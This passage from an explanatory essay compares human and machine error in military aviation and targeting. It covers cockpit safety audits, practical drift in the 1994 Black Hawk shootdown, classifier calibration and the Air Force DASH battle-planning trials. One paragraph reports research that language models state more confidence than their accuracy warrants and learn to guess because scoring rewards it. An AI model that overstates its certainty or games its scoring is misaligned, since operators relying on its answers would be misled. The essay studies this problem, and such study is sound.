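They also thought that one person's repeated checks resemble each other. If a valve is in the wrong position and nothing marks the right one, they estimated that an inspector who walks past it daily has only a 20% chance of noticing within 30 days, because the wrong position comes to look normal. With thirty different inspectors, one a day, the chance of at least one of them noticing would be 96%. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they make it less surprising that staff could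 review the Minab school's entry several times without changing it.

How much the worst day matters depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If every error does the same damage, the two armies do equal harm on average. But an army might survive two mistaken attacks a day, while 100 in one afternoon could bring another country into the war. If harm grows with the square of the day's errors, the independent posts do about 6 units of harm a day on average and the identical programs do 200. Single errors in the watch example also differ in harm. Misreading 500 as 502 would hardly ever change a decision, while a wrong label could put a bus on a target list.

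### "Most accidents are human error"

People who want more automation often cite the share of accidents that human error causes. Kelly and Boring list figures of 90% for accidents at sea, 60% to 87% for airlines and 65% for commercial nuclear power. Wiegmann and Shappell's *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps* attributes over 75% of the US Navy's most serious jet and helicopter accidents between 1990 and 1996 at least partly to human error.

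Removing the pilot would seem to prevent three-quarters of the accidents. Drones offer a rough check on this, since their pilots sit on the ground and software does more of the flying. Kevin Williams sorted the American military's drone accidents by cause, and some had more than one.

| Drone | Accidents | Human factors | Failure of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 239 | 28% | 65% |
| Hunter | 32 | 47% | 50% |
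| Shadow | 24 | 21% | 42% |
| Predator | 12 | 67% | 42% |

Human error mostly accounted for a smaller share of accidents in drones than in crewed aircraft, but drones generally had a much higher accident rate. They were cheap, and some had wooden propellers and poor protection against rain.

Automating a task can also merely change the recorded cause of an accident from human error to machine failure. A Hunter pilot stood beside the runway and landed the aircraft by remote control, with left and right reversed whenever it flew towards him. Landing errors by these pilots contributed to 7 of the 32 Hunter accidents, or 22%. The Shadow landed automatically, and failures of its landing system contributed to 6 of 24 accidents, or 25%. These percentages don't show which method was safer, because they don't account for the number of landings.

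The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on who classifies them. Aviation Today (2005) reports that a Defense Department study attributed 17% of drone accidents to human error, that other studies put the figure between 34% and 51%, and that an Air Force study of 221 accidents found human factors in 60.2%. Some accidents could be classified as either human or machine error. A bug in planning software once gave a Global Hawk drone a taxiing speed of 155 knots, and it ran off the runway at a turn. Williams counted this under human factors. In another case, a Shadow crew ordered a damaged aircraft to cut its engine, but the aircraft never received the command. The control station held the command and sent it to a second Shadow when the crew took control of that aircraft in flight, and the second Shadow crashed. Williams classified this as both a crew error and a display fault.

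Crewed accidents are also hard to classify in a single column for "cause". In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* that the Army's investigators found the key factor was two broken radio transmissions, which kept the crew from receiving details from air traffic control.

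### Shares and rates

If people cause *h* accidents per 100,000 flight hours and everything else causes *m*, the human share is

*h* ÷ (*h* + *m*).

The share of accidents attributed to human error rises when human error causes more accidents, but also when equipment failure causes fewer. Suppose an air force starts with 6 accidents from human error and 14 from equipment failure, a human share of 30%. Over twenty years, better engines cut the equipment accidents to 2 and better training cuts the human ones to 4. The human share has risen to 67%, even though human error now causes a third fewer accidents than before.

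Shappell and Wiegmann similarly found, in *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92*, that accidents from human error and accidents from mechanical or environmental causes both declined over the period, but those from human error declined much more slowly. When this happens, human error accounts for a growing share of accidents even as it causes fewer of them.

A rising share of accidents from human error can also be bad news. Writing for the Army's safety centre, Koch (2021) reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* that human error accounted for 40% of Shadow accidents in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. The rate of moderately serious Shadow accidents nearly doubled over about the same period. If the rate of all Shadow accidents doubled, accidents from human error became nearly five times as frequent per hour, while the rest rose by less than half. Annual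 flying had fallen from about 77,000 hours to 31,000, so crews may have lacked practice. The share rose in both the Navy and Shadow figures, but for opposite reasons that can be distinguished only by comparing the rates.

Recent American figures mix counts and rates. The Associated Press, in *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025), reported that the rate of severe military aviation accidents per flight hour was 55% higher in the 2024 budget year than four years earlier. Defense One gives the Army's 2024 rate as 1.9 per 100,000 hours, nearly four times that of 2022. The figures for 2026 are mainly counts. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows*, reported in July that accidents had already passed the previous year's total. Walsh (2026), in *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High*, counted 16 accidents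 of the most serious kind in the Navy's fiscal year, the most since 2014. The United States fought a war in 2026 and presumably flew more, so these counts may overstate any rise in the rate.

CNN (2026) estimated the year's rate of major accidents for the Apache attack helicopter at about 6.24 per 100,000 flight hours, and cited an Army newsletter that attributed just over half of Apache accidents mainly to human error. Multiplying the two figures would not give the rate of major accidents caused by pilots, because the newsletter's share includes minor incidents. Even a correct rate would count errors per flight hour, not per decision, and would leave out the times a pilot saved an aircraft from a failing machine.

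### Spatial disorientation

The strongest case for trusting an instrument over a person comes from flying in cloud. Pilots keep their balance partly with three fluid-filled canals in each inner ear. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends tiny hairs, and the brain interprets this bending as rotation. If the turn continues steadily for perhaps 20 seconds, the fluid catches up, the hairs straighten and the feeling of turning stops.

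In clear weather the pilot can see the horizon and ignores these sensations. In cloud or on a dark night, a pilot in a long, banked turn can feel perfectly level. Levelling the wings then pushes the inner-ear fluid against the hairs the other way, which feels like a turn in the opposite direction, and the pilot may bank back into the original turn to correct it. In a steep bank the aircraft loses height, and pulling back on the stick without levelling the wings only tightens the spiral. Flying schools therefore teach pilots to trust the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's angle to the horizon, over their own sense of balance.

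A pilot's average accuracy in sensing which way is up doesn't show how reliable that sense is in cloud. Most flying happens in sight of the horizon, so the average over a career would be very high, but after a long turn in cloud the pilot's sense is wrong nearly every time. The illusion is also a common-cause failure in people, because anyone with a normal inner ear is prone to it. A second pilot in the same cockpit may therefore feel the same thing. The attitude indicator doesn't depend on an inner ear, and its rare faults are unrelated to the illusion.

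Pilots learn to check their instruments against each other rather than rely on any single one. If the attitude indicator shows level flight while the altimeter shows a descent and the compass shows a turn, the pilot should suspect the attitude indicator. An operator looking at a classifier's label often has no other reading to compare it with.

The attitude indicator measures an angle, much as Aegis measured the altitude of Flight 655. The pilot's rule of trusting the instruments would have helped the crew of the *Vincennes* with altitude, but not with the "F-14" label, which someone had inferred from a stray signal. A yellow box around a truck in Maven is also an inference, even though it looks like an instrument reading, so the case for trusting gyroscopes doesn't apply to it.

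### Data that would settle it

To compare people with a classifier, researchers would have to give both the same objects, information and time limit, and establish independently what each object was.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 955 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 25 | 5 |

The person made 30 errors and the machine 20. Only the 40 objects on which one was right and the other wrong help show which is more accurate. The person was wrong on 25 of these and the machine on 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If these proportions held in general, the researchers would need about 3,100 objects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The five shared errors are also worth recording, because the person and the machine are unlikely to catch them by checking each other.

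Measuring rare, terrible errors takes far larger trials than measuring common ones. If a machine makes no errors in *n* independent cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Researchers would also have to sort the errors into misses and false alarms, and estimate the harm each would have caused.

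To measure human error, the trial would have to include tired people with a minute to decide at three in the morning, since HEART and SPAR-H both imply that error rates from rested volunteers in a quiet room would be a poor guide to theirs. The NRC has collected measured human error data from the research literature for a newer method, IDHEAS, but nuclear operators and targeting staff do different work. Armed forces could gather their own figures by logging every identification, including the correct ones and the errors that someone caught in time.

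The objects would also have to come from many places. If the 3,100 images came from 31 drone flights, 100 from each, and errors within a flight had a correlation of 0.1, the images would carry about as much information as 284 independent ones. A classifier could also pass such a trial comfortably without having been tested in snow.

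## How operators overlook their own small mistakes

People can log an error they corrected in time only if they noticed it, and they notice some kinds of error far more easily than others.

### Slips that show and mistakes that don't

People usually catch a slip because the result differs from what they intended. An operator who selects the wrong track sees the wrong symbol light up and tries again, perhaps within a second, and may not remember the mistake an hour later. Lapses are harder to catch, since a forgotten check leaves no sign on the screen. Crews use checklists partly for this reason.

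When a plan is based on a mistake, the operator at first sees the result they expected. An operator who mistakes farm lorries for a supply column and attacks them sees them burn, as planned. Only later evidence, such as a photograph of sacks of onions in the wreckage, can show that the plan was wrong. In 1984 the psychologist David Woods reported a similar pattern in simulated emergencies at nuclear power stations. Experienced crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out an action but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were discovered only when somebody new looked at the problem.

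Even a slip can go unnoticed for too long. In December 1995, an American Airlines crew descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) recounts that the computer listed a beacon at Bogotá first, and the crew picked the first item out of habit. The aircraft began turning towards Bogotá, which was behind it. This should have exposed the slip, but the crew noticed too late, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

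### Observers in the cockpit

In 1994, the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines began putting observers in the spare cockpit seat on ordinary scheduled flights to find out how often crews make errors on days when nothing goes wrong. The method became known as the line operations safety audit (LOSA). Observers noted each error, who made it, whether anyone detected it and what resulted.

The audits depend on confidentiality. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, explain that crews who feared punishment would put on an "angel performance" for the observer. Airlines therefore had to agree with their pilots' associations that nobody would be punished for what an observer saw. Analysts outside the airline received the records without names and checked the coding.

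Merritt and Klinect summarise 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. About 80% of the flights had at least one error, and the average was three. Crews failed to detect, or detected and let pass, about 45% of the errors. This figure doesn't distinguish between a missed callout that a pilot never noticed and one that a pilot noticed but decided didn't matter.

About a quarter of the errors led to a further error or put the aircraft in an unsafe state, such as flying at the wrong speed. Since 45% of errors got no response, at least 20% of all errors, or roughly 2,700, got no response and had no such consequence. By their figures, more than half of aircraft-handling errors had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors.

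Crews also let some serious deviations pass. On about 5% of flights, the aircraft approached the runway outside the limits for a stable approach, for example too high or too fast. Only 5% of those crews (about 11 out of 227 in a sample of this size) broke off and went around. Merritt and Klinect think the others knew they were outside the limits, and suggest commercial pressure, poor airmanship and bravado as possible reasons for continuing.

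These figures leave out many mistakes in Reason's sense. An observer can see a pilot dial in the wrong altitude but can't see a wrong belief about the weather unless the pilot acts on it.

### Military audits

In the US Air Force's own audits, a trained observer typically watches 200 to 300 routine flights, or the same number of maintenance or cargo jobs, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Line Operations Safety Audit*. One aim is to detect "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually start treating workarounds and shortcuts as normal.

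Crews in Air Mobility Command, which flies the Air Force's transport and tanker aircraft, often take such shortcuts. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) analysed 700 observations made between 2019 and 2023. Crews deliberately departed from a standard at least once on 40% of flights, usually by changing how they ran a checklist or divided the work between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. They mismanaged such a departure on only 10% of flights, and this rarely put the aircraft in an unsafe state.

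Tired crews seem to handle their errors worse. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Threat and Error Management Performance*, Hood, Powell and colleagues compared 245 flights on which at least one member of the cockpit crew reported fatigue with 307 on which nobody did. The fatigued crews mismanaged 29% of their errors in cross-checking each other, compared with 24% for the rested crews. They mismanaged 20% of their unstable approaches, compared with 9% for the rested crews. The paper lists only the most significant differences, so the average effect of fatigue is probably smaller. Still, the results support the argument that machines have an advantage because they don't tire. A tired person may also be a poor judge of whether an error is harmless enough to ignore.

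### Practical drift

Shortcuts can look safe for years because most are safe on most days. If a check catches a problem once in 500 flights, a crew that skips it for 100 flights has an 82% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and will reasonably start to think the check is pointless.

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an American army officer who became a scholar of organisations, attributed the accident largely to what he called practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

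In Snook's account, headquarters write rules for the worst case, when every unit's actions affect the others. On ordinary days the units hardly affect each other, so each finds quicker ways to do its own job but assumes that the others still follow the written rules. That assumption does no harm until the units suddenly depend on each other again.

The helicopter flights had drifted in this way from written orders, which barred allied aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe how the Black Hawks flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had an official exception. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception.

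The AWACS crews had also drifted from procedure. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand each one over at the boundary to a second controller, who handled those inside. The helicopters usually spent a few minutes just across the boundary, so handing them over and back seemed a waste of effort, and the first controller kept them. The Black Hawks therefore stayed on his radio frequency, which the fighters were not using, and kept transmitting the identification code for aircraft outside the zone.

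That day the helicopters flew on from Zakhu towards Irbil, deep in the zone. The controller didn't recognise the code word for their destination and thought they were still near the boundary. Mountains hid them from the radar, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the screens.

When the F-15 pilots detected two slow aircraft, their electronic queries got no lasting friendly reply. They reported the contacts twice to the AWACS, and nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. Each pilot then made a single pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the helicopters' markings. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that made them look like Iraq's Russian-built Hinds, and the pilots' training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground, without the tanks. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that they were Hinds. The wingman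 answered "tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

The general in command believed from personal experience that the system was working. He often rode in the Black Hawks, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was tracking them well. He also flew F-16s, whose pilots received the helicopters' schedule at their briefings, and he assumed that the F-15 pilots received it too. In fact, the F-16 pilots had the schedule because the head of their squadron had gone out of his way to get it.

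An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the case. Most were small, and many had been harmless before. If three units each run an independent safeguard that catches 90% of misidentifications, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If practice drifts until each safeguard catches only half, one in eight gets through. Each unit can see that it has relaxed its own safeguard, but not that the other two have relaxed theirs.

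Practical drift doesn't fully explain the shootdown. Operation officials interviewed for GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) said the F-15 pilots had discipline problems. A week before the shootdown, some of them had at first ignored an instruction to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The officials also saw no reason for haste on 14 April, because the helicopters threatened nobody. One suggested that rivalry with the F-16 pilots had made the F-15 pilots too eager to shoot. The helicopters' wrong identification code may also have mattered less than it seemed, because a later Air Force analysis found that the fighters should still have received a friendly reply to some of their queries.

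Snook blamed the missing handover on a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues disagree, pointing out that controllers normally didn't hand over the helicopters even when sitting side by side. If they are right, drift explains the missing handover better than the broken terminal does.

### How people count a machine's errors

People who forget or excuse their own errors may remember a machine's errors well. To study this problem for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for three-quarters of a second. About half contained a camouflaged soldier. The students said whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were. They then saw the answer of a "contrast detector", software that supposedly scanned the picture for a human shape.

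Afterwards some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. They then had to choose in advance whether to use their own answers or the detector's in ten randomly chosen trials, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers. In a related experiment, 67% did so even though the detector had made half as many errors as they had. When the researchers asked for reasons in one of the experiments, 23% of the students wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

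If a student was right 80% of the time and the detector 90%, the student gave up only an expected 50 cents by betting on his or her own eyes, and might have found it more fun. An officer choosing a target has stronger reasons to pick the better source, but also has more pride and responsibility at stake.

The results were different when the students saw the detector's answer first. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides, with or without a detector that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students' error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people who see a machine's answer before giving their own over-rely on it more often than they under-rely on it.

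The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Anyone who gives some weight to good advice will err more often when the advice is wrong. A student who always followed the 90% aid would be wrong every time it was wrong, yet might still do better than every other student. If the two rates are read as plain proportions, then over 200 slides with the 90% aid, the students made about 5 errors on the 20 slides where the aid was wrong and about 23 on the 180 where it was right. Ignoring good advice would then have caused more errors than following bad advice.

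In one of Skitka's experiments, students monitored gauges and a map with the help of an aid that failed to announce 6 of 100 events. They later estimated, on average, that it had missed about 19 in 100. Yet they had followed about four of the six wrong instructions it gave. People can evidently overestimate how often a machine fails and still not notice when it is failing.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond to seeing an algorithm err. In some of their experiments, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how accurate they were. Then everyone chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they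 had also seen it do better than the person. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced their confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger mistakes did not consistently reduce their confidence in the person.

Participants tended to think that people learn from their mistakes and models do not. This is reasonable if the model is a fixed formula, but it justifies choosing the person only if the person improves enough to outperform the model. In Grove's studies, experience did not give the judges that advantage.

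People also know more about their own errors than about a machine's. They can remember that a phone call distracted them and tell themselves it won't happen again. In a 2003 paper, Dzindolet and four colleagues reported that students who saw an aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

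### Errors not worth correcting

Counting every slip can make people look much worse than they are. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) started from the premise that flight crews err every day, and that what matters is how they manage their errors. Ignoring an error can be good management, because a pilot who stops during a busy landing to repeat a callout that no longer matters may miss something important.

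Skilled people also correct errors without stopping to analyse them. Merritt and Klinect give the example of a crew who enter the approach for the wrong parallel runway into the computer and miss the mistake when they check the entry. Once the aircraft starts heading for the wrong runway, the crew do better to switch off the autopilot and fly to the correct one by hand than to work out what went wrong in the computer.

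*Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) includes figures from three airlines that show how misleading a raw count can be. The third column below is the product of the first two.

| Airline | Errors per flight | Share with consequences | Errors with consequences per 100 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 18% | 15 |
| B | 1.9 | 25% | 48 |
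| C | 2.5 | 7% | 18 |

Crews at airline C made almost three times as many errors as those at airline A, but only slightly more errors that had consequences. They may have been sloppier about minor procedures, or better at catching their mistakes. Observers at C also recorded far fewer outside problems, such as bad weather or difficult instructions from air traffic control, so a typical error there may have been less dangerous.

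The reply is strong, but the Black Hawk case shows a limit to it. Keeping the helicopters with the first controller was harmless while they stayed near the boundary, and an observer on any earlier flight would have recorded an error with no consequence. Crews can judge reasonably well whether an error matters on the current flight, but they are much worse placed to judge whether a habit removes a safeguard that another unit relies on. Helmreich and colleagues therefore recommend that airlines not punish errors but do act on deliberate rule-breaking, by enforcing the rule or, if it is a bad one, rewriting it. Air Mobility Command has used its audits to simplify checklists.

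### Whether machines notice their own errors

A classifier's wrong label is more like a mistake than a slip, because the program runs in the same way whether the label is right or wrong. New data can change the label, as British investigators thought would have happened to the Tornado in 2003 if the Patriot crew had waited. Without new data, the nearest thing to self-doubt is a confidence score, the probability that the program assigns to its own answer. A program is well calibrated if, for every score *c*,

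P(label is right, given a score of *c*) = *c*.

Of all the objects it labels with 90% confidence, 90% should then be what it says they are.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that image classifiers had become more accurate but also overconfident. For one that sorted pictures into 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 17 percentage points. They reduced it to about one point with a simple correction. A classifier gives each category *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities. Guo and colleagues divided all the scores by a number *T* first:

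*p*ᵢ = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ (*e*^(*z*₁/*T*) + … + *e*^(*z*ₙ/*T*)).

A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, so the program reports less confidence. The engineer chooses the *T* that best fits a set of pictures with known answers. The category with the highest score stays the same, so the program makes as many errors as before, but the operator can better judge which labels to doubt.

The correction works only while the new pictures resemble those used to choose *T*. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by blurring and otherwise degrading images. As accuracy fell, confidence didn't fall enough to match. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. The program trained without pictures of snow could therefore report high confidence in every one of its wrong labels.

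Language models, which armed forces use to summarise intelligence and draft plans, have a related problem in that their confidence does not always match their accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy after initial training. After further training to make it more helpful, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about ten times as large. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Karina and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but the models' stated confidence was consistently higher than their accuracy.

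In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues partly blame hallucination on how developers score models. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get zero, a model does best by always guessing. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If the deduction is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Newer models may be better calibrated than those in these tests, but developers who score them without deductions still reward guessing.

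People are overconfident as well. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people for the odds that their answers to general-knowledge questions were right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten. Engineers can measure a program's confidence on thousands of cases and correct every copy at once. An air force can't adjust its officers this way, but it could record how sure they were and show them how often they were right.

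### One log for both

An error log is misleading if it counts one side's first answers and the other side's final ones. Suppose that during an exercise an operator's first identification is wrong 30 times, and the operator corrects 20 of these before anyone acts on them. A classifier's first label is wrong 40 times, and it corrects 28 as the objects come closer. That leaves 10 errors for the operator and 12 for the classifier, but a log that counted the operator's final answers and the classifier's first ones would show 10 and 40.

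A cockpit-style observer who counted all the operator's errors but only the classifier's wrong final labels would report 30 errors for the operator and 12 for the classifier, and conclude that the machine was much better. An operator who remembered every wrong label on the screen but forgot the errors they had quickly corrected themselves would report 10 errors for the operator and 40 for the classifier. Applying the same rule to both gives a small difference, whether the count includes all errors (30 for the operator and 40 for the classifier) or only uncorrected ones (10 and 12).

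A fair log of human and machine errors would record the time and stated confidence of each answer, and any later change. Someone who didn't know whether the operator or the machine had given an answer would judge whether it was right. The log would code each error as cockpit observers already do, by whether anyone detected it, what they did about it and what followed. It should also note departures from procedure on both sides, such as an operator leaving out a second check or a technician switching off a warning, because these may do no harm until much later.

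Operators would have to trust that their commanders wouldn't use the log against them. The F-15 pilots of 1994 faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and Leveson and colleagues note that the explanations the pilots gave immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later. Software companies may be equally reluctant to report small errors because they have contracts to protect. The airlines dealt with their pilots' fears by removing names and sending the records to outside analysts. An armed force could do the same for its operators, but it can hardly hide who made a program that every unit uses.

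## Specialist machines and generalist people

A log of this kind would also show which cases people and machines each get wrong. Many people already expect a machine trained on one task to beat people at that task, and people to cope better with situations nobody foresaw. If that is right, armed forces could give familiar work to machines and leave the unexpected to people.

### Fitts's list

The American psychologist Paul Fitts gave this idea its classic form in a 1951 report on air traffic control. He and his colleagues listed what people and the machines of the day each did better. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly,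 repeating a routine, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Some of the human advantages have since disappeared. Machines now store information better than people do, and cameras can detect light too faint for the eye. Whether humans are still better at improvisation and judgement is disputed, and those two abilities are mostly what people mean when they call humans generalists.

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the list itself. They argued that an engineer can't hand one task to a machine without changing the rest of the job. Automation gives people new tasks, such as preparing data for the program and working out what it is doing, and they can fail at these too.

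Under Fitts's scheme, Maven's software does the dull work of searching drone video so that analysts are free to think, but people first had to label the images it learned from. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, told The Wire China that military volunteers did this at first and were inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract just for labelling. If a bored volunteer labels a lorry as a launcher, the mistake can later reappear as a machine error.

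### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked in 2009 when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others who decide well in seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The expert must work in surroundings regular enough for the same signs to mean the same thing each time, and must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander's work meets both conditions fairly well, but predicting wars ten years ahead meets neither, however confident the pundit feels.

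They also warned that a professional may have excellent intuition about one part of the job and poor intuition about another, and may not notice when a task falls in the second part.

Kahneman and Klein set conditions for algorithms too. The designers need to know which facts matter, and they need a reliable measure of success and a supply of similar past cases. Circumstances must also be unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete. Meehl's formulas usually met these conditions. On the first day of a war against a new enemy, neither a classifier nor an officer does. The argument for generalists therefore holds only if people lose less of their accuracy than machines do when familiar patterns stop holding.

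### Battle plans in Las Vegas

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with military planners in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of the job of an air battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight.

SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the April run tested tools for working out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against a given target or other object. American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, the crews handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, officials say in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’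 in Air Force experiment*. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then ran the programme, said that machine errors were "on par with human error", but the Air Force gave no error rate for people or machines. Because the crews used the AI second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

The July run involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had produced three courses of action, or proposed plans, in about 16 minutes, and the software ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, put the speed gain in the same experiment much lower, at sixteen-fold. The two officers may have timed different parts of the work.

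Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such an error is easy to miss because the weapon suits the target and the plan fails only because of the weather. If an officer needs a minute to check each of ten plans, the total time rises from the software's eight seconds to about ten minutes, which is not much better than the original sixteen minutes.

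The Air Force nevertheless considered the software about as accurate as the people. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adds that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. One fault must therefore have caused at least two-thirds of that program's errors. A programmer could fix this common-cause failure in every copy at once.

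The software also depended on the battle managers it was competing against. Developers watched them work and sat beside them during the simulations. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the participants, describes airmen teaching the companies "to speak the language". He also says the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

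### 97% against 48%

In the third run, in September, the teams had to generate whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

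Ohlund explained several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Only one tool, out of those from six companies and an Air Force team, scored 97%, while the 48% appears to describe the human plans as a whole. Picking the best score tends to overstate how good that tool is, even when all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't tell whether software in general beat the crews or only one company's tool did.

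That company had also prepared its data well. All participants received about 20 pages of documents, from the commander's intentions to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company's developers cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text into a form their program could use. The airmen had to read everything and recall it under deliberate time pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Fitts, by contrast, had listed long-term memory as a human strength.

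The people were also working with unfamiliar data. Real figures on weapons are classified, and getting new software approved for classified networks can take months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. This was a handicap for airmen who knew the real figures, but not for the software, which had not been used with either set before.

Most importantly, many of the problems lay outside the airmen's training. They knew air operations, but the scenarios involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. At the July run, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger had said that when he needed to investigate something, he immediately thought of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He said he lacked the training to make full use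 of other services' equipment.

So the people in DASH were the narrow specialists. Mucheberger had built up intuition through years of practice with aircraft and kept thinking of aircraft after the problem had changed, as Kahneman and Klein would have predicted. The software had information on every service's equipment in the same briefing and had no habits from any of the services.

This counts against the idea that people are good generalists, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle surprises. The problems were unfamiliar to the airmen, but somebody had foreseen them. The briefing contained the facts needed to solve them, including the probability that each weapon would defeat a given target, whereas a surprise in war is often something a briefing leaves out.

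Weather had caused the typical error of the July run, but the September simulation could not fully include it. People running the exercise announced weather effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A program can take an explicit fact like a closed airfield into account. To avoid the July error, the software would have had to connect cloud with how an infrared sensor works, and it is unclear whether anything in September tested that again.

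Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only about 67% of the plans (0.97¹³) would be free of error.

### The runs of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools from different companies so that each passed its output to the next. The tools identified objects, matched them with forces, and generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the tools. Ohlund said analysis was still under way and gave no error rates.

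Linked tools can turn a small error into a large one. If the first tool mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, the second may choose a weapon well suited to sinking patrol boats, and the third may plan an excellent route. A judge who scored only the final plan against the stated target would call it valid.

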